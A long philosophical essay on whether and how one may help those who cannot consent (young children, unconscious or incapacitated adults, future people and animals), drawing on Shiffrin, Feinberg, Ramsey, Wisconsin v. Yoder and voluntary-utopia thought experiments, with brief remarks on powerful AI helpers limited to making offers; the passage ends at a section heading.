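# Helping those who cannot consent: children, incapacitated adults, future people and animals

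## What consent does, and who cannot give it

Consent is a competent person's informed and voluntary permission. It makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong that person. A surgeon who cuts into a patient, for example, commits battery unless she has consented. Consent also matters in sexual ethics, business and politics, but philosophers and lawyers have worked out the idea most fully in medicine. An ancient Hippocratic text advised physicians to conceal most things from their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an ethos of trust in the doctor's judgement gave way in the 20th century to one that puts patients in charge of their own care. For medical research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

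All of this assumes that whoever is being helped can give or refuse consent. Young children, people in a coma, people not yet born and animals cannot, and many of them badly need help.

Suppose a helper can cure a serious disease with one safe, cheap injection. The helper approaches a competent adult with the disease, a five-year-old with it, an unconscious stranger with it, a sick fox, and a couple whose planned child would inherit the disease unless they take the cure before conception. The adult can say yes or no. The couple can too, but only about their own bodies and plans. The five-year-old, the stranger and the fox cannot give an answer that counts as consent, and the couple's child does not exist.

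### What a yes changes

A person who consents agrees to let someone else do a particular thing to her, under a particular description. A man who lets a physician examine him for testicular cancer has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, illustrates the effect of consent with a borrowed car. A traveller late for a flight asks to take a friend's car. If the friend agrees, the traveller no longer has an obligation to the friend not to take it. Taking the car might still be wrong overall, if the trip matters little and the friend's family will be stranded for days. Consent therefore settles whether an act wrongs the person who consented, not whether the act is right. It also gives nobody a reason to act. If the adult agrees to the injection, the helper may give it, but any reason to give it comes from the good it will do her.

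Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares this power to magic, because a nod can remove a long-standing barrier to what other people may do. *The Scope of Consent* points out that a right against being touched keeps out intruders, but would also keep out a doctor whose care the right-holder wants. The power to consent lets her admit the doctor without giving up the protection. She may use that power for good reasons or bad ones, on a whim, or to impress her boss. This discretion is a large part of being in charge of one's own life, since a person who could give permission only when it was wise would be living under someone else's idea of wisdom.

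The power to consent includes the power to refuse. If a competent adult withholds consent to a substantial intervention in her body, it is impermissible even if it is meant to help her, physicians recommend it, other people would benefit, or she agreed to it last week but changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes an exception for severe danger to third parties. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and may die as a result. Doctors must respect the refusal even if they think it is a terrible mistake.

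### Why an offer respects the person

An offer adds an option without changing the others, so if the adult turns down the cure, she is no worse off than if the helper had never offered it. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. If the adult already has a right to the cure, she should have it, so a helper who withholds it until she signs over her house is making a threat, even if the helper politely calls it an offer.

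A dying person can voluntarily consent to a cure even though she would otherwise die, because the offer did not take her alternatives away. If having no decent alternative made consent involuntary, no doctor could legitimately treat anyone who was dying.

In *Kantian Perspectives*, the philosopher Fahmy describes a smoker who wants to quit but keeps failing, and whose friend hides her cigarettes without telling her. They agree completely about what is good for the smoker. The friend still acts paternalistically, on an account that Fahmy adapts from Seana Shiffrin: the friend means to affect something within the smoker's own sphere, does it for the smoker's sake, and substitutes her own judgement or agency for the smoker's because she thinks it superior. If the friend had offered to hide the cigarettes and the smoker had accepted, the cigarettes would have ended up in the same place without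 the friend making that substitution.

Sarah Conly, who defends some coercive paternalism, asks why it should be more respectful to stand by while people defeat their own goals. She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that interference can help them get what they themselves want. Fahmy replies that mature moral agents have the authority to choose their own ends and the means to them, and that this authority does not require perfect reasoning. Respect rules out help that bypasses a person's agency, but a helper may still inform, persuade and offer help.

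Fahmy's reply is a good argument for an offers-only agent, meaning a person, state or powerful AI that may help someone only by making an offer the person is free to decline. But the reply concerns competent adults, and it depends entirely on a standing that the adult being helped has and that the fox, at least, does not.

### Constraint and duty

A helper has two moral requirements to meet. One is a constraint against acting on people without their consent, and the other is a duty of beneficence, which means promoting other people's good.

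The constraint only forbids, so a person can satisfy it towards everyone at once by doing nothing. It also forbids more than harm. Giving the adult an injection in her sleep, against her known wishes, would wrong her even if it cured her completely and left no mark. The duty of beneficence, by contrast, requires action. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that for Kant it is a "wide" duty, which sets an end (the happiness of others) without specifying precisely what to do for it or how much. A "narrow" duty, such as the duty to respect others, allows less latitude, and nobody may break a narrow duty to serve a wide one. So the helper's wish to do the adult good does not have the same standing as her refusal.

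How much beneficence demands is a matter of long dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* places Bernard Gert at one end, for whom helping is an ideal and becomes an obligation only through a role such as a doctor's. At the other end is Peter Singer's early view that the well-off must keep giving until a further gift would cost them as much suffering as it relieved. Between the two lies an influential set of conditions for a duty to rescue:

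- someone risks a significant loss to a basic interest;
- the helper's action is necessary to prevent it;
- the action is likely to succeed;
- it puts no significant risk, cost or burden on the helper, and the expected benefit outweighs any burden that remains.

If no one else has the cure, the helper beside the unconscious stranger meets all of these conditions. The example makes the cure safe and cheap so that a helper who walks on cannot use danger or expense as an excuse. The only excuse left is that the stranger could not consent.

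An offers-only agent needs both requirements, because the duty gives it a reason to make offers and the constraint gives it a reason to ask first.

### When nobody can answer

The constraint is commonly worded in two ways: act on people only if they have agreed, or never act on them if they have refused. The difference seldom matters with a competent adult who is awake, because the helper can ask and wait for a reply. But the unconscious stranger can neither agree nor refuse, so the first wording forbids even helping them, and the second does not rule out harming them.

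If a helper needs consent, they cannot help someone who is unable to give it. A helper carrying a cure would have to withhold it from a stranger who cannot accept it. A right that its holder could normally waive to let a doctor treat them would instead block the treatment and harm the person it is meant to protect.

If a helper may act whenever the person does not object, people who cannot object lose their protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to perform an experimental procedure on her. This is a gross violation, even though she does not object and is not trying to do anything that the surgeon prevents. The stranger who was cured was silent too, so requiring consent would forbid both acts and requiring only the absence of an objection would permit both. Neither rule distinguishes the cure from the experiment.

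The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence defines paternalism as intentionally overriding a person's known preferences for her own benefit. The helper knows nothing of the stranger's preferences, so giving the injection is not paternalistic under this definition. This answers the usual objection about paternalism, but it does not show that the injection is permissible.

Whether those who cannot consent need some substitute for it depends partly on why consent matters. The entry on informed consent discusses seven reasons, and finds difficulties with each: protecting people's welfare, respecting their autonomy, preventing abuse, maintaining trust, honoring their ownership of themselves, keeping them out of others' arbitrary control, and preserving their personal integrity. Some of these reasons weaken or disappear without the capacity to decide. The argument from welfare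 relies on patients usually being the best judges of their own good, which a five-year-old facing an injection is not. The usual argument from autonomy concerns living by a plan one has chosen, and a fox has no such plan. But the worries about abuse and arbitrary control grow stronger, because someone who cannot complain is easy to exploit. Someone who values consent mainly for the sake of autonomy may therefore conclude that the fox needs no substitute for it, while someone who values it as a defence against domination will think that the fox and the stranger need some other safeguard.

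The five-year-old may pull her arm away, and the fox will probably bite. Neither can give informed consent, but a valid refusal may require less capacity or information than valid consent does. Suppose a competent patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. His choice is uninformed and so, on the usual account, not autonomous, yet medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him. The encyclopedia infers that refusing an intervention in one's body is often valid even for someone who lacks the capacity or information to consent autonomously. It is harder to say how far this applies to a child who is frightened of needles.

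### How the cases differ

Those who cannot consent differ in whether they ever could, whether they ever will be able to, and whether they exist at all, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one group. These differences determine what a helper can base a decision on.

The five-year-old will gain capacity if she lives. Some decisions can wait until then, and one day she can judge what adults did to her in the meantime, though their actions will also have shaped the person who judges. Kant forbids forcing a gift on people according to one's own idea of their happiness, but he makes an exception for "young children and the insane". Baron and Fahmy think an important part of promoting children's happiness is helping them become adults who can set and pursue their own ends, which may mean pursuing things for them that they do not yet endorse. Curing the five-year-old clearly serves that purpose,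 because she will never set any ends of her own if she dies of the disease.

The unconscious stranger had capacity before and may regain it. He has beliefs, habits and perhaps written instructions about his treatment, but the helper has no time to find out what he values. A person with advanced dementia also formed values over her life, but she will not recover the ability to speak for them, and her present wishes may conflict with them. Kant uses the phrase "the insane" to put adults like these in the same exception as toddlers, although an adult may have spent fifty years forming the values that a toddler has yet to form.

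Some adults have never been able to make decisions of this sort and never will be, because they were born with a profound intellectual disability. A helper has no earlier instructions to consult and cannot wait for the person to gain capacity. These adults do have likes, fears and attachments, which the people close to them often know well.

The couple's future child does not yet have a body to inject, a wish to respect or ignore, or a right that the helper could violate. The parents can accept or refuse the cure, but the child would have the disease. Choices made before conception can also affect which child comes into existence, a complication that does not arise in the other cases.

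A fox exists, suffers and can run away, but it has never been able to consent and never will be. *The problem of the Kantian line* describes the problem this raises for an ethics that places value in rationality. Small children, dogs and cats all seem to fall outside the line, which would mean that nobody owes them anything, and hardly anyone believes that. Appealing to future capacity would bring the child back inside the line, but not the fox or an adult whose lifelong disability rules out that capacity.

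Writers on artificial intelligence have raised the question about superintelligence, a system far more able than any human. *Consent across power differentials*, a short online post, states the general difficulty that a powerful helper can influence, even without meaning to, any sign it uses to check that it is respecting someone's wishes. An experienced babysitter already knows what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each room, so choosing the room partly determines the child's answer. If a helper could predict adults that well, the competent adult in the example would still say yes or no, but her answer would be weaker evidence that the choice had been hers.

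There are five main views of what an offers-only agent may do for those who cannot answer. The strictest requires actual consent, so the helper may not inject anyone who has not given it. The second is that the offer should wait, if possible, until the person can answer. The third allows someone else, such as a parent or guardian, to answer for them. The fourth is that it is enough that they would agree under stated conditions. On the fifth, what the agent may do depends on what is good for them, with their own signs of willingness or unwillingness as a check.

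## The view that only actual consent will do

Taken literally, the strictest view would leave the five-year-old and the stranger untreated, because neither has agreed to the injection. The Nuremberg Code was just as strict about medical research. *The proxy dilemma* explains that the World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki broke with the Code by introducing consent by proxy.

Few people who take consent this seriously would let the stranger die. The more plausible form of the view allows a helper to act without consent to save someone from a greater harm, but not merely to make her life better. Whether this view is defensible depends on whether those two kinds of help really differ.

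### Gold from the air

The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), an article mainly about whether parents can harm a child by having it. She imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They are not poor, though they would be better off with more money. Because of tensions between the two islands, he cannot visit or ask them what they want. So he turns part of his fortune into a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from an aeroplane. He tries to miss people but knows he may hit someone.

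Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall. But he doubts he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had asked him, and he is not sure he would go through it again. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has still harmed Unlucky and is accountable for the broken arm.

She supports this with cases about unconscious patients, and the argument runs as follows:

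1. Breaking a woman's arm harms her, even if it leaves her better off overall.
2. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her from a greater harm, such as death.
3. Nobody may break her arm without her consent to give her a supernormal memory or twenty extra points of IQ, even if she would gain more than she lost.
4. Both women come out ahead and neither agreed, so the net gain cannot explain why only the rescuer acts permissibly.
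5. The explanation is that the rescuer prevents a harm, while the better memory is a pure benefit, meaning one that adds a good to someone's life without preventing or removing a harm.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared acts that hurt people but leave them better off to a rescue that injures the person saved. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her article, Shiffrin objects that the rescuer prevented a greater harm, while Wealthy did not. The two injured people also have different claims afterwards. Shiffrin (2012) writes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that a patient who is glad of a benefit she never asked for may still demand compensation for the harm that came with it, whereas a rescued patient cannot reasonably do so.

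### Why removing harm might be special

A simple explanation is that nearly everyone wants to live, while fewer people would accept a broken arm for a better memory, so the rescuer is making a safer guess about what the patient would agree to. This rival justification of rescue relies on hypothetical consent, and Shiffrin does not think it covers every case. She borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which people are willing to go hungry to build a religious monument. Donors may reasonably give them food even though the recipients would prefer help with the monument. The recipients have no right to dictate what the donors give, but the donors know exactly what they want, and the food still seems to come first.

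Shiffrin connects harm with the will. Pain, disease and injury put a person in a condition that is foreign to her and that she has to endure. Having an ordinary memory is not such a condition, even if she would enjoy a better one. So a rescuer who breaks her arm imposes one such condition to prevent a worse one, while a helper who breaks it to improve her memory imposes one when she was not in any. This is a reasonable account of why a helper needs a person's own agreement before hurting her to benefit her. It does not make every benefit trivial, and Shiffrin allows that someone may identify so strongly with a good she already has that losing it would harm her.

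### Research that does not help the child

Unlucky at least received the gold, but in much medical research one person bears the risk and others benefit. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, Saul Krugman fed hepatitis virus to children with intellectual disabilities. Parents who agreed to enroll a child in the study could skip a long waiting list for admission to the school.

The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that no parent can authorise research on a child that has no bearing on the child's own treatment. According to *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children* (Byrne 1979), Ramsey saw researcher and subject as "joint adventurers" in a common cause. He held that only free and informed consent can make them so, and that without it the researcher uses the subject as an object. Nobody can volunteer on a child's behalf, and trying to do so would be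 "to treat a child as not a child". A sick child may receive an untested drug if other remedies have failed and the drug may help her recover. Her parents then decide whether the possible benefit to her is worth the risks.

Ramsey also noted that English and American law protects people from being touched without consent even when the touch does no damage, and he applied the same protection to children. This fills a gap in the case for the strict view, because Shiffrin's argument is only about harming people in order to benefit them. Her argument gives no reason to withhold a memory drug that a helper could painlessly add to the stranger's drip. But if altering the stranger's body without permission wrongs him whether or not it hurts, the helper must withhold that drug too.

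The Catholic theologian Richard McCormick replied in 1974 that parents may consent to a child's treatment because the child would choose life and health, and would choose them because she ought to. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* contrasts this with the more familiar approach of asking what the patient would want. McCormick extended the argument to research, reasoning that people are social beings who flourish partly by sharing the work of controlling disease, so a child ought to take part too. But the experiment must involve no discernible risk, notable pain or notable inconvenience, and must promise considerable benefit to others. He did not accept that a larger benefit could justify a larger risk.

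William May objected that a small child is not a moral agent and has no obligations, so there is nothing she ought to choose. He held that parents may have her treated because they have a duty to help her, without presuming her consent. Byrne agrees that presumed consent is "fiction rather than fact", though he would let parents allow a harmless procedure if the child plainly does not mind being touched.

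May's objection is convincing, and it also applies to Ramsey's claim that emergency treatment is justified because a doctor may assume the patient's consent. An unconscious patient has not consented, even if the doctor assumes otherwise. The doctor may act because the patient is in danger and the doctor can help. Shiffrin's argument fits this better, since it justifies the rescue by the harm prevented and does not rely on assumed consent.

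Ramsey accepted that his rule could hold back improvements in children's health. In 1976 he wrote that researchers must "sin bravely", which is hard to reconcile with a moral prohibition. He and McCormick both put their arguments to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose *Research Involving Children* (1977) preceded the current US regulations. Those regulations are closer to McCormick's position because they let researchers, with a parent's permission, run a minimal-risk study that offers the child no benefit.

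### The cure and the second syringe

The exception for rescue allows the helper to cure the five-year-old and the unconscious stranger, because the injection prevents far more harm than it causes. The exception would not apply if the stranger carried a card refusing the injection, because it covers only people whose wishes are unknown. Shiffrin suggests that people who do not want to be rescued have a greater burden to make that known than people who do not want unrequested benefits. This seems fair, since a rescuer rarely has time to ask.

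Now suppose the helper has a second syringe, with a drug that would give either patient an excellent memory. The helper may not use it on either of them, even though the needle is already out and most people who take the drug are pleased with it. The helper can offer it to the stranger when he wakes up. But if the cure also improved memory, the helper could still give it, because preventing the disease is enough to justify the injection.

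The strict view therefore still allows an offers-only agent to do a good deal for people who cannot answer, such as stopping a haemorrhage, treating an infection or pulling a toddler out of a pond. It is hard to say which other kinds of help the view allows.

### Vaccination, schooling and ageing

A vaccine cures nothing in a healthy child, who might never have caught the disease it prevents. Shiffrin still counts vaccination as preventing harm, because she is willing to treat susceptibility to disease as a harm in itself. *Some Acts Really Harm* considers a parent who uses moderate force on a child resisting a medically advisable vaccination. The parent harms the child in some respect, but probably not all things considered. If only harm all things considered mattered, Wealthy would not have harmed Unlucky either. Someone who approves of the vaccination but objects to dropping the gold therefore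 needs something like Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and providing a benefit.

Some vaccinations are harder to justify this way. Rubella is usually mild in a young boy, and much of the reason for vaccinating him is to protect pregnant women and their babies. To that extent he is like Ramsey's research subject. A defender of the strict view has to show that the boy's own small benefit is enough to justify vaccinating him, or accept some version of McCormick's argument.

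Schooling is harder to justify on this view. Learning to read seems to be a pure benefit, since a four-year-old who cannot read is not ill or in pain. But an adult who cannot read is badly obstructed in a society full of forms and signs. Shiffrin accepts that harm can depend on surroundings. She writes that being deaf is often a harm in a mostly hearing community, but may have been a much smaller one, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people used sign language. She also thinks there may be a duty to provide enough education for people to develop their capacities. Such a duty would justify teaching children to read, but probably not teaching them Latin or the violin.

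If harm depends on a person's surroundings, the line between preventing harm and enhancing someone can move when those surroundings change. Suppose the helper offers the memory drug to adults and most of them accept. Schools and employers begin to take an excellent memory for granted, and a child without one struggles as an illiterate child would today. The helper could then give her the drug to prevent a harm. It would have made the enhancement permissible by changing the world around her, only through offers that adults were free to decline.

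Philosophers who agree that harm is a bad condition, and need not leave anyone worse off than before, may still disagree about whether slowing ageing prevents harm. Shiffrin is willing to count natural death and ordinary inabilities as harms, however common they are. On her view, a treatment that slowed ageing would prevent harm, although it might change a life more than any memory drug. Elizabeth Harman measures harm against a healthy bodily state, and her list of harms includes disease and premature death. Dying at 95 is not obviously premature, so on her account the treatment might be a pure benefit. Frances Kamm and I. Glenn Cohen worry that Shiffrin's approach counts too many things as harms, and ageing is a good example.

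This hardly matters for the stranger, because ageing is slow and the helper can ask him next week, but it matters a great deal for an adult whose lifelong disability means that nobody will ever be able to ask her. Whether she gets the treatment would depend entirely on which account of harm the helper adopts.

### When the helper could easily act

The strict view is attractive partly because a helper who does nothing seems to harm no one. But Shiffrin finds it plausible, though she does not settle the point, that someone who fails to relieve another person's suffering when she easily could harms him, even if he is no worse off than before. If she is right, a helper that has a cure and walks past the stranger harms him, and waiting for his consent is no excuse.

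This reasoning does not extend to the second syringe, since having an ordinary memory is not a form of suffering. The problem there is that the benefit can be far larger than the harm. Suppose a pinprick would give the child fifty more years of vigorous and happy life, and that this is a pure benefit. It is hard to accept that the pinprick should be forbidden because it hurts slightly.

Shiffrin describes a weaker version of her principle that avoids this result. Under it, harming someone to benefit her without consent is not always wrong, but needs a stronger justification than harming her to save her. The benefit might have to be especially large, or the benefactor might have to act from a good motive and accept liability for any harm. Wealthy could then drop his gold so long as he paid for broken arms. But having to pay does little to restrain a very rich helper, which could afford to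 act without asking almost whenever it liked. Payment also would not cover everything people might object to. Shiffrin notes that a large gift from a known giver can create hierarchy, dependence and debts of gratitude, and a child who owed her abilities to a powerful helper might mind these more than the needle.

### What parents do every day

Parents routinely impose small harms and risks on children for the sake of pure benefits. They drive them to the beach, make them practise the piano, and take them skiing, where some of them break an arm just as Unlucky did. Taken literally, the strict view would rule out almost all outings except visits to the doctor. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats research on children as one case of the wider problem of exposing people to risk without their consent, which also arises with flood defences and stored radioactive waste, and finds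 that traditional moral theories do not handle this problem well.

A defender can reply that some outings are justified because a childhood without play, travel or music would be a harm, even if missing any one outing would not. A better reply is that parents have a special relationship with their children. Shiffrin says that legitimate personal relations may help justify pursuing some benefits even when one could be preventing harm instead. May's account of medical treatment also rests on what parents owe their children, and raising a child involves more than keeping her free of disease and injury.

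These terms still allow ordinary parenting, but the permission belongs to the parents. Most people would call it bad luck if a mother took her daughter skiing and the girl broke her arm, but they would call the police if a stranger took the girl skiing without asking anyone, even if she enjoyed herself and came home unhurt. An offers-only agent with no relationship to the child is in the stranger's position.

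## The view that the offer should wait until the person can answer

On the second view, the helper should wait about thirteen years, until the five-year-old is an adult, and then offer her the memory drug, because there is no use in asking her at five whether she wants a better memory. In the meantime, the helper should make sure she will still have the choice.

Both views withhold the drug, the strict view because it is a pure benefit that she has not agreed to, and the waiting view because she can decide later and loses little by waiting. The difference matters when a choice would disappear unless someone acted soon, because the waiting view then gives the helper a reason to act even if the child is in no danger. Schooling is hard to justify on the strict view but easy on the waiting view, because a child who never learns to read will find most careers closed by the time she is old enough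 to pick one.

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* partly supports this view. Anyone deciding what is best for a person who lacks capacity must consider whether he is likely to have it later and, if so, when. According to the Act's official notes, this is because the decision might be able to wait until he can make it himself. The Act does not require waiting, since likely recovery is one circumstance to weigh against others. But the decision-maker must help him take part as fully as is practicable, which sometimes shortens the wait. For example, a doctor who treats the infection that has left an old man confused may be able to ask him about his hip operation the following week.

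### Rights held in trust

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for keeping a child's choices open in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Millum explains that Feinberg began from the rights adults have to run their own lives, such as the right to practise a religion. A young child cannot use these rights yet, so Feinberg thought that adults should hold them in trust for her. Other people can violate them in advance. For example, someone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would already have violated her right to walk down the pavement one day. Feinberg called these rights collectively the child's right to an open future.

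A trustee sometimes has to refuse a child what she wants. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's remark that respect for a child's future autonomy often requires "preventing his free choice now". A nine-year-old who wants to give up school for good has to stay, because as an adult she might want to be an engineer.

That woman will not be a neutral judge of her upbringing, since the people who held her rights in trust also helped to form her character. Feinberg saw that she needs a self in order to shape her own life, and that she cannot have made that self from nothing. According to Murdoch, he answered that character develops gradually. A baby has leanings of her own, and at each stage the child contributes more to the person she is becoming. This seems right, so the helper need not leave every question until she turns eighteen. She can choose her own hobbies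 at eight and have a say about her school at twelve.

### Which options to keep

Feinberg was inconsistent about how open a child's future has to be. He wrote that education should send a child into the adult world "with as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere he objected only to closing "certain key options".

The philosopher Claudia Mills criticised the more ambitious version in 2003. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, she argued that parents cannot avoid steering their children, because encouraging one option closes down others. A girl who practises the piano every afternoon has little time for football. People also disagree about which futures are open. An outsider notices that an Amish child will not become a doctor or a scientist, while an Amish parent sees a choice between farming, blacksmithing and woodworking.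 Mills preferred to ask which options parents encourage and which they discourage. She also complained that Feinberg valued children's future lives above their present ones.

Millum adds two cases. In the first, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home, free of charge. Graeme refuses, so his daughter can never join. In the second, Shamina takes an enticing job in another city, where her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language than his old one. Both parents have narrowed what their children can later do, but it is hard to believe that either has violated their child's rights.

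These objections defeat the claim that adults must keep as many options open as they can, but the case for delaying the memory drug does not depend on that claim. The helper has one decision to make and can leave it to the person it concerns, with little harm to her.

Millum also doubts that a child's future autonomy gives anyone a reason to hold back today. If Amitabh agrees to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. A small child is not yet autonomous, so on this view there is no autonomy to respect. This goes too far, because taking away a child's choice today may wrong the adult who would later have made it, just as poisoning a well today wrongs whoever drinks from it next year.

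Millum's argument about the baby's legs is stronger. Cutting them off would be an assault even if she were never going to walk, so the example does not show that future choices are protected in their own right. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, he concludes that the child's interests and her less controversial rights can support whatever is sound in claims about an open future. A helper could accept this and still wait, provided that the child has an interest in making the decision herself.

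### Two operations on a baby

Suppose parents want their newborn son circumcised for no medical reason. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, asks whether Feinberg's principle of that name applies to this operation. The son could never undo it, but if his parents wait, he can still have it later if he wants. He would then have to arrange the surgery as an adult and would remember it, but he would get to decide about a permanent change to his own body. The argument for waiting rests on his present right against unnecessary surgery as well as his future autonomy.

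The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* sets the boy's bodily integrity against other interests, including his own interest in belonging to his community. If his neighbours would treat him as an outsider until he had the operation, having it at eighteen would not make up for a childhood spent excluded. If they would accept him in the meantime and let him choose later, he would lose little by waiting.

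Waiting has much greater disadvantages for a baby girl born deaf whose parents are considering a cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into electrical signals and passes them to the hearing nerve. Children learn to speak in their first years, and Millum notes that some skills are very hard to learn later. The girl could still accept the implant if a helper offered it when she turned eighteen, but it would probably help her speech far less than it would have in infancy, so by waiting the helper would already have decided against most of the benefit.

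Early surgery also has drawbacks. It carries risks that she did not agree to, and a childhood devoted to learning to speak might cut her off from sign language and from other deaf people. But her parents can teach her to sign as well, and she can stop using the implant as an adult if she dislikes it. Someone who wants to leave her the choice therefore has good reason to give her the implant early and teach her both speech and sign.

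Some deaf people would answer that a child who signs already has a full language and doesn't need fixing. This is a disagreement about how much speech would add to her life. Waiting until she can answer cannot settle it, because learning to speak will be much harder by then.

### Children in voluntary utopias

Deferring an offer also assumes that the child will hear of it when she grows up and be able to accept it. Writers who have designed societies around voluntary membership have found this hard to arrange.

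In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes it as one that protects individual rights and does not use its power to make people moral or save them from themselves. In the last part of the book, Nozick imagines a framework in which people found and join communities of every kind, including very illiberal ones, and may leave when they like. Natural Rights Libertarian's blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points to page 330, where Nozick concedes that young children must somehow learn "the range of alternatives in the world" but leaves open how.

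Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a wizard who discovers an empty archipelago and gives directions and a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, lesbian separatists another, and people who want to lose weight a third. Up to this point the wizard is close to an offers-only agent, but then a Christian couple have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian.

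The wizard's united government gives a child a free ticket out as soon as she asks for one, and destroys any city that tries to keep her. Alexander does not think this is enough, because an abused child may be too young to know that she can escape, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. So the government also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and makes all children take a class about the other communities, taught by its own representative. The class includes directions to the nearest official who can help them leave.

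The guarantee of exit fits an offers-only rule fairly well if the rule allows force against people who obstruct an offer, since stopping a child's parents from locking her in does not force her to leave. The compulsory class fits less well because neither she nor her parents may decline it.

A wizard who would only make offers could invite every family to the class and accept their refusals. But the parents most likely to refuse would be those who did not want their children to hear about other places. He could instead make the offer to the children once they had grown up. But a woman of twenty who cannot read, knows nobody outside her village and expects damnation if she leaves would find it very hard to accept, even though she would be free to decline.

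The Natural Rights Libertarian post argues against compulsory education laws. A community needs something to trade, so it has a strong incentive to teach its children useful skills, and trade brings news of the outside world. If parents neglect a child's education anyway, she can sue them or the community's leaders as an adult. An advantage of this approach is that it deals with actual harm in a particular family. But she would need to know what she had missed and how to reach a court, and damages would not give her another childhood. The post also considers letting a relative sue on her behalf. That might bring the case earlier, but someone else would again be speaking for her.

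Compulsory classes are also dangerous, because the government decides what they teach. In Alexander's story, the list of communities always begins with the government's capital, which the government considers a neutral, inoffensive choice. Whoever first describes the world to every child will influence which offers those children later accept, even without lying.

A society that makes only offers to adults therefore still needs someone to teach and protect its children while they cannot choose. An agent that only makes offers may rely on parents, schools or a state for this, but it cannot do all of it through offers that parents are free to refuse.

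### The Amish and high school

The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and it prosecuted Amish parents who took their children out after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen. As Murdoch recounts, the Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger wrote that if the state tried to "save" a child by requiring two more years of school, it would largely influence, or even determine, the child's religious future.

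Feinberg thought this missed the point, because the purpose of intervening would be to let the child determine his own future. He stopped short of saying that the court had decided wrongly. The political theorist William Galston objected that families inevitably shape children, and he defended parents' freedom to live by their deepest beliefs and educate their children accordingly. Murdoch replies that Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values and objected only when they took away the child's freedom to choose differently as an adult.

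Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. According to the newspaper The Echo (2014), he thought the children were entitled to be heard because the ruling put their future, not their parents', at risk. One of the three children, fifteen-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified that high school went against her own religious views, so Douglas accepted the result in her father's case. The other two had not testified.

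Feinberg and Douglas both gave weight to the child's own future, but they might have treated Frieda differently. Douglas let Frieda's answer count. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a paper on the philosophy of education, points out that Feinberg's trustee protects children's rights partly against the children themselves. That trustee might have kept Frieda in school for the sake of the woman she would be at twenty-five.

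The case for overruling her is weaker than the case for protecting a baby's legs. Someone who leaves school at fourteen can study later, though it will be harder and may strain her ties to her community. She would also have spent those two years learning to run a farm, so keeping her in a classroom has a drawback even if she later chooses an Amish life. An offers-only agent could offer her lessons at fifteen and again at twenty-five. It would harm her much more to reach twenty-five without knowing that she could accept.

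### When waiting is no use

Without the cure, the five-year-old would die before she could say whether she wanted it. Waiting would preserve none of her choices, so the view supports treating her now. The same goes for the unconscious stranger if he would die before he could answer.

The prospect of recovery should still affect how the helper treats him. The official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* make the same point about decisions that cannot wait. Suppose the stranger also has a crushed leg, and a surgeon can save his life either by amputating it tonight or by stabilising it at no greater risk. She should stabilise it and let him decide about amputation when he wakes.

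Some people will never be able to answer. If a helper postponed every optional benefit for a woman with a profound lifelong intellectual disability, she would never receive any of them. Feinberg's rights in trust are for children who can be expected to become autonomous, so they cover neither her nor the fox. A helper also cannot ask a woman with advanced dementia, who has lost the ability to answer, or the couple's future child, who does not exist yet.

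The helper often does not know when, or whether, the person will be able to answer. A patient with a brain injury may recover in a month, in a year or never, and he goes without the help while the helper waits. The less likely he is to recover, the harder it is to justify leaving the decision to him, and eventually someone else has to make it.

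## The view that someone else may answer for them

The five-year-old cannot answer the helper, but her mother can. On the third view, the helper should offer the injection to a proxy, someone with authority to accept or refuse on another's behalf. An offers-only agent can then keep its rule without leaving the child ill or waiting until she grows up.

Hospitals already turn to relatives when a patient cannot decide. A competent adult's refusal of a cure counts because the body is her own, and she is the one who stays ill. When a mother refuses a cure for her daughter, the daughter stays ill, and the consent rule no longer protects the patient's control over her own body. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the mother's answer counts, and what she may not agree to.

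### Why a parent may answer

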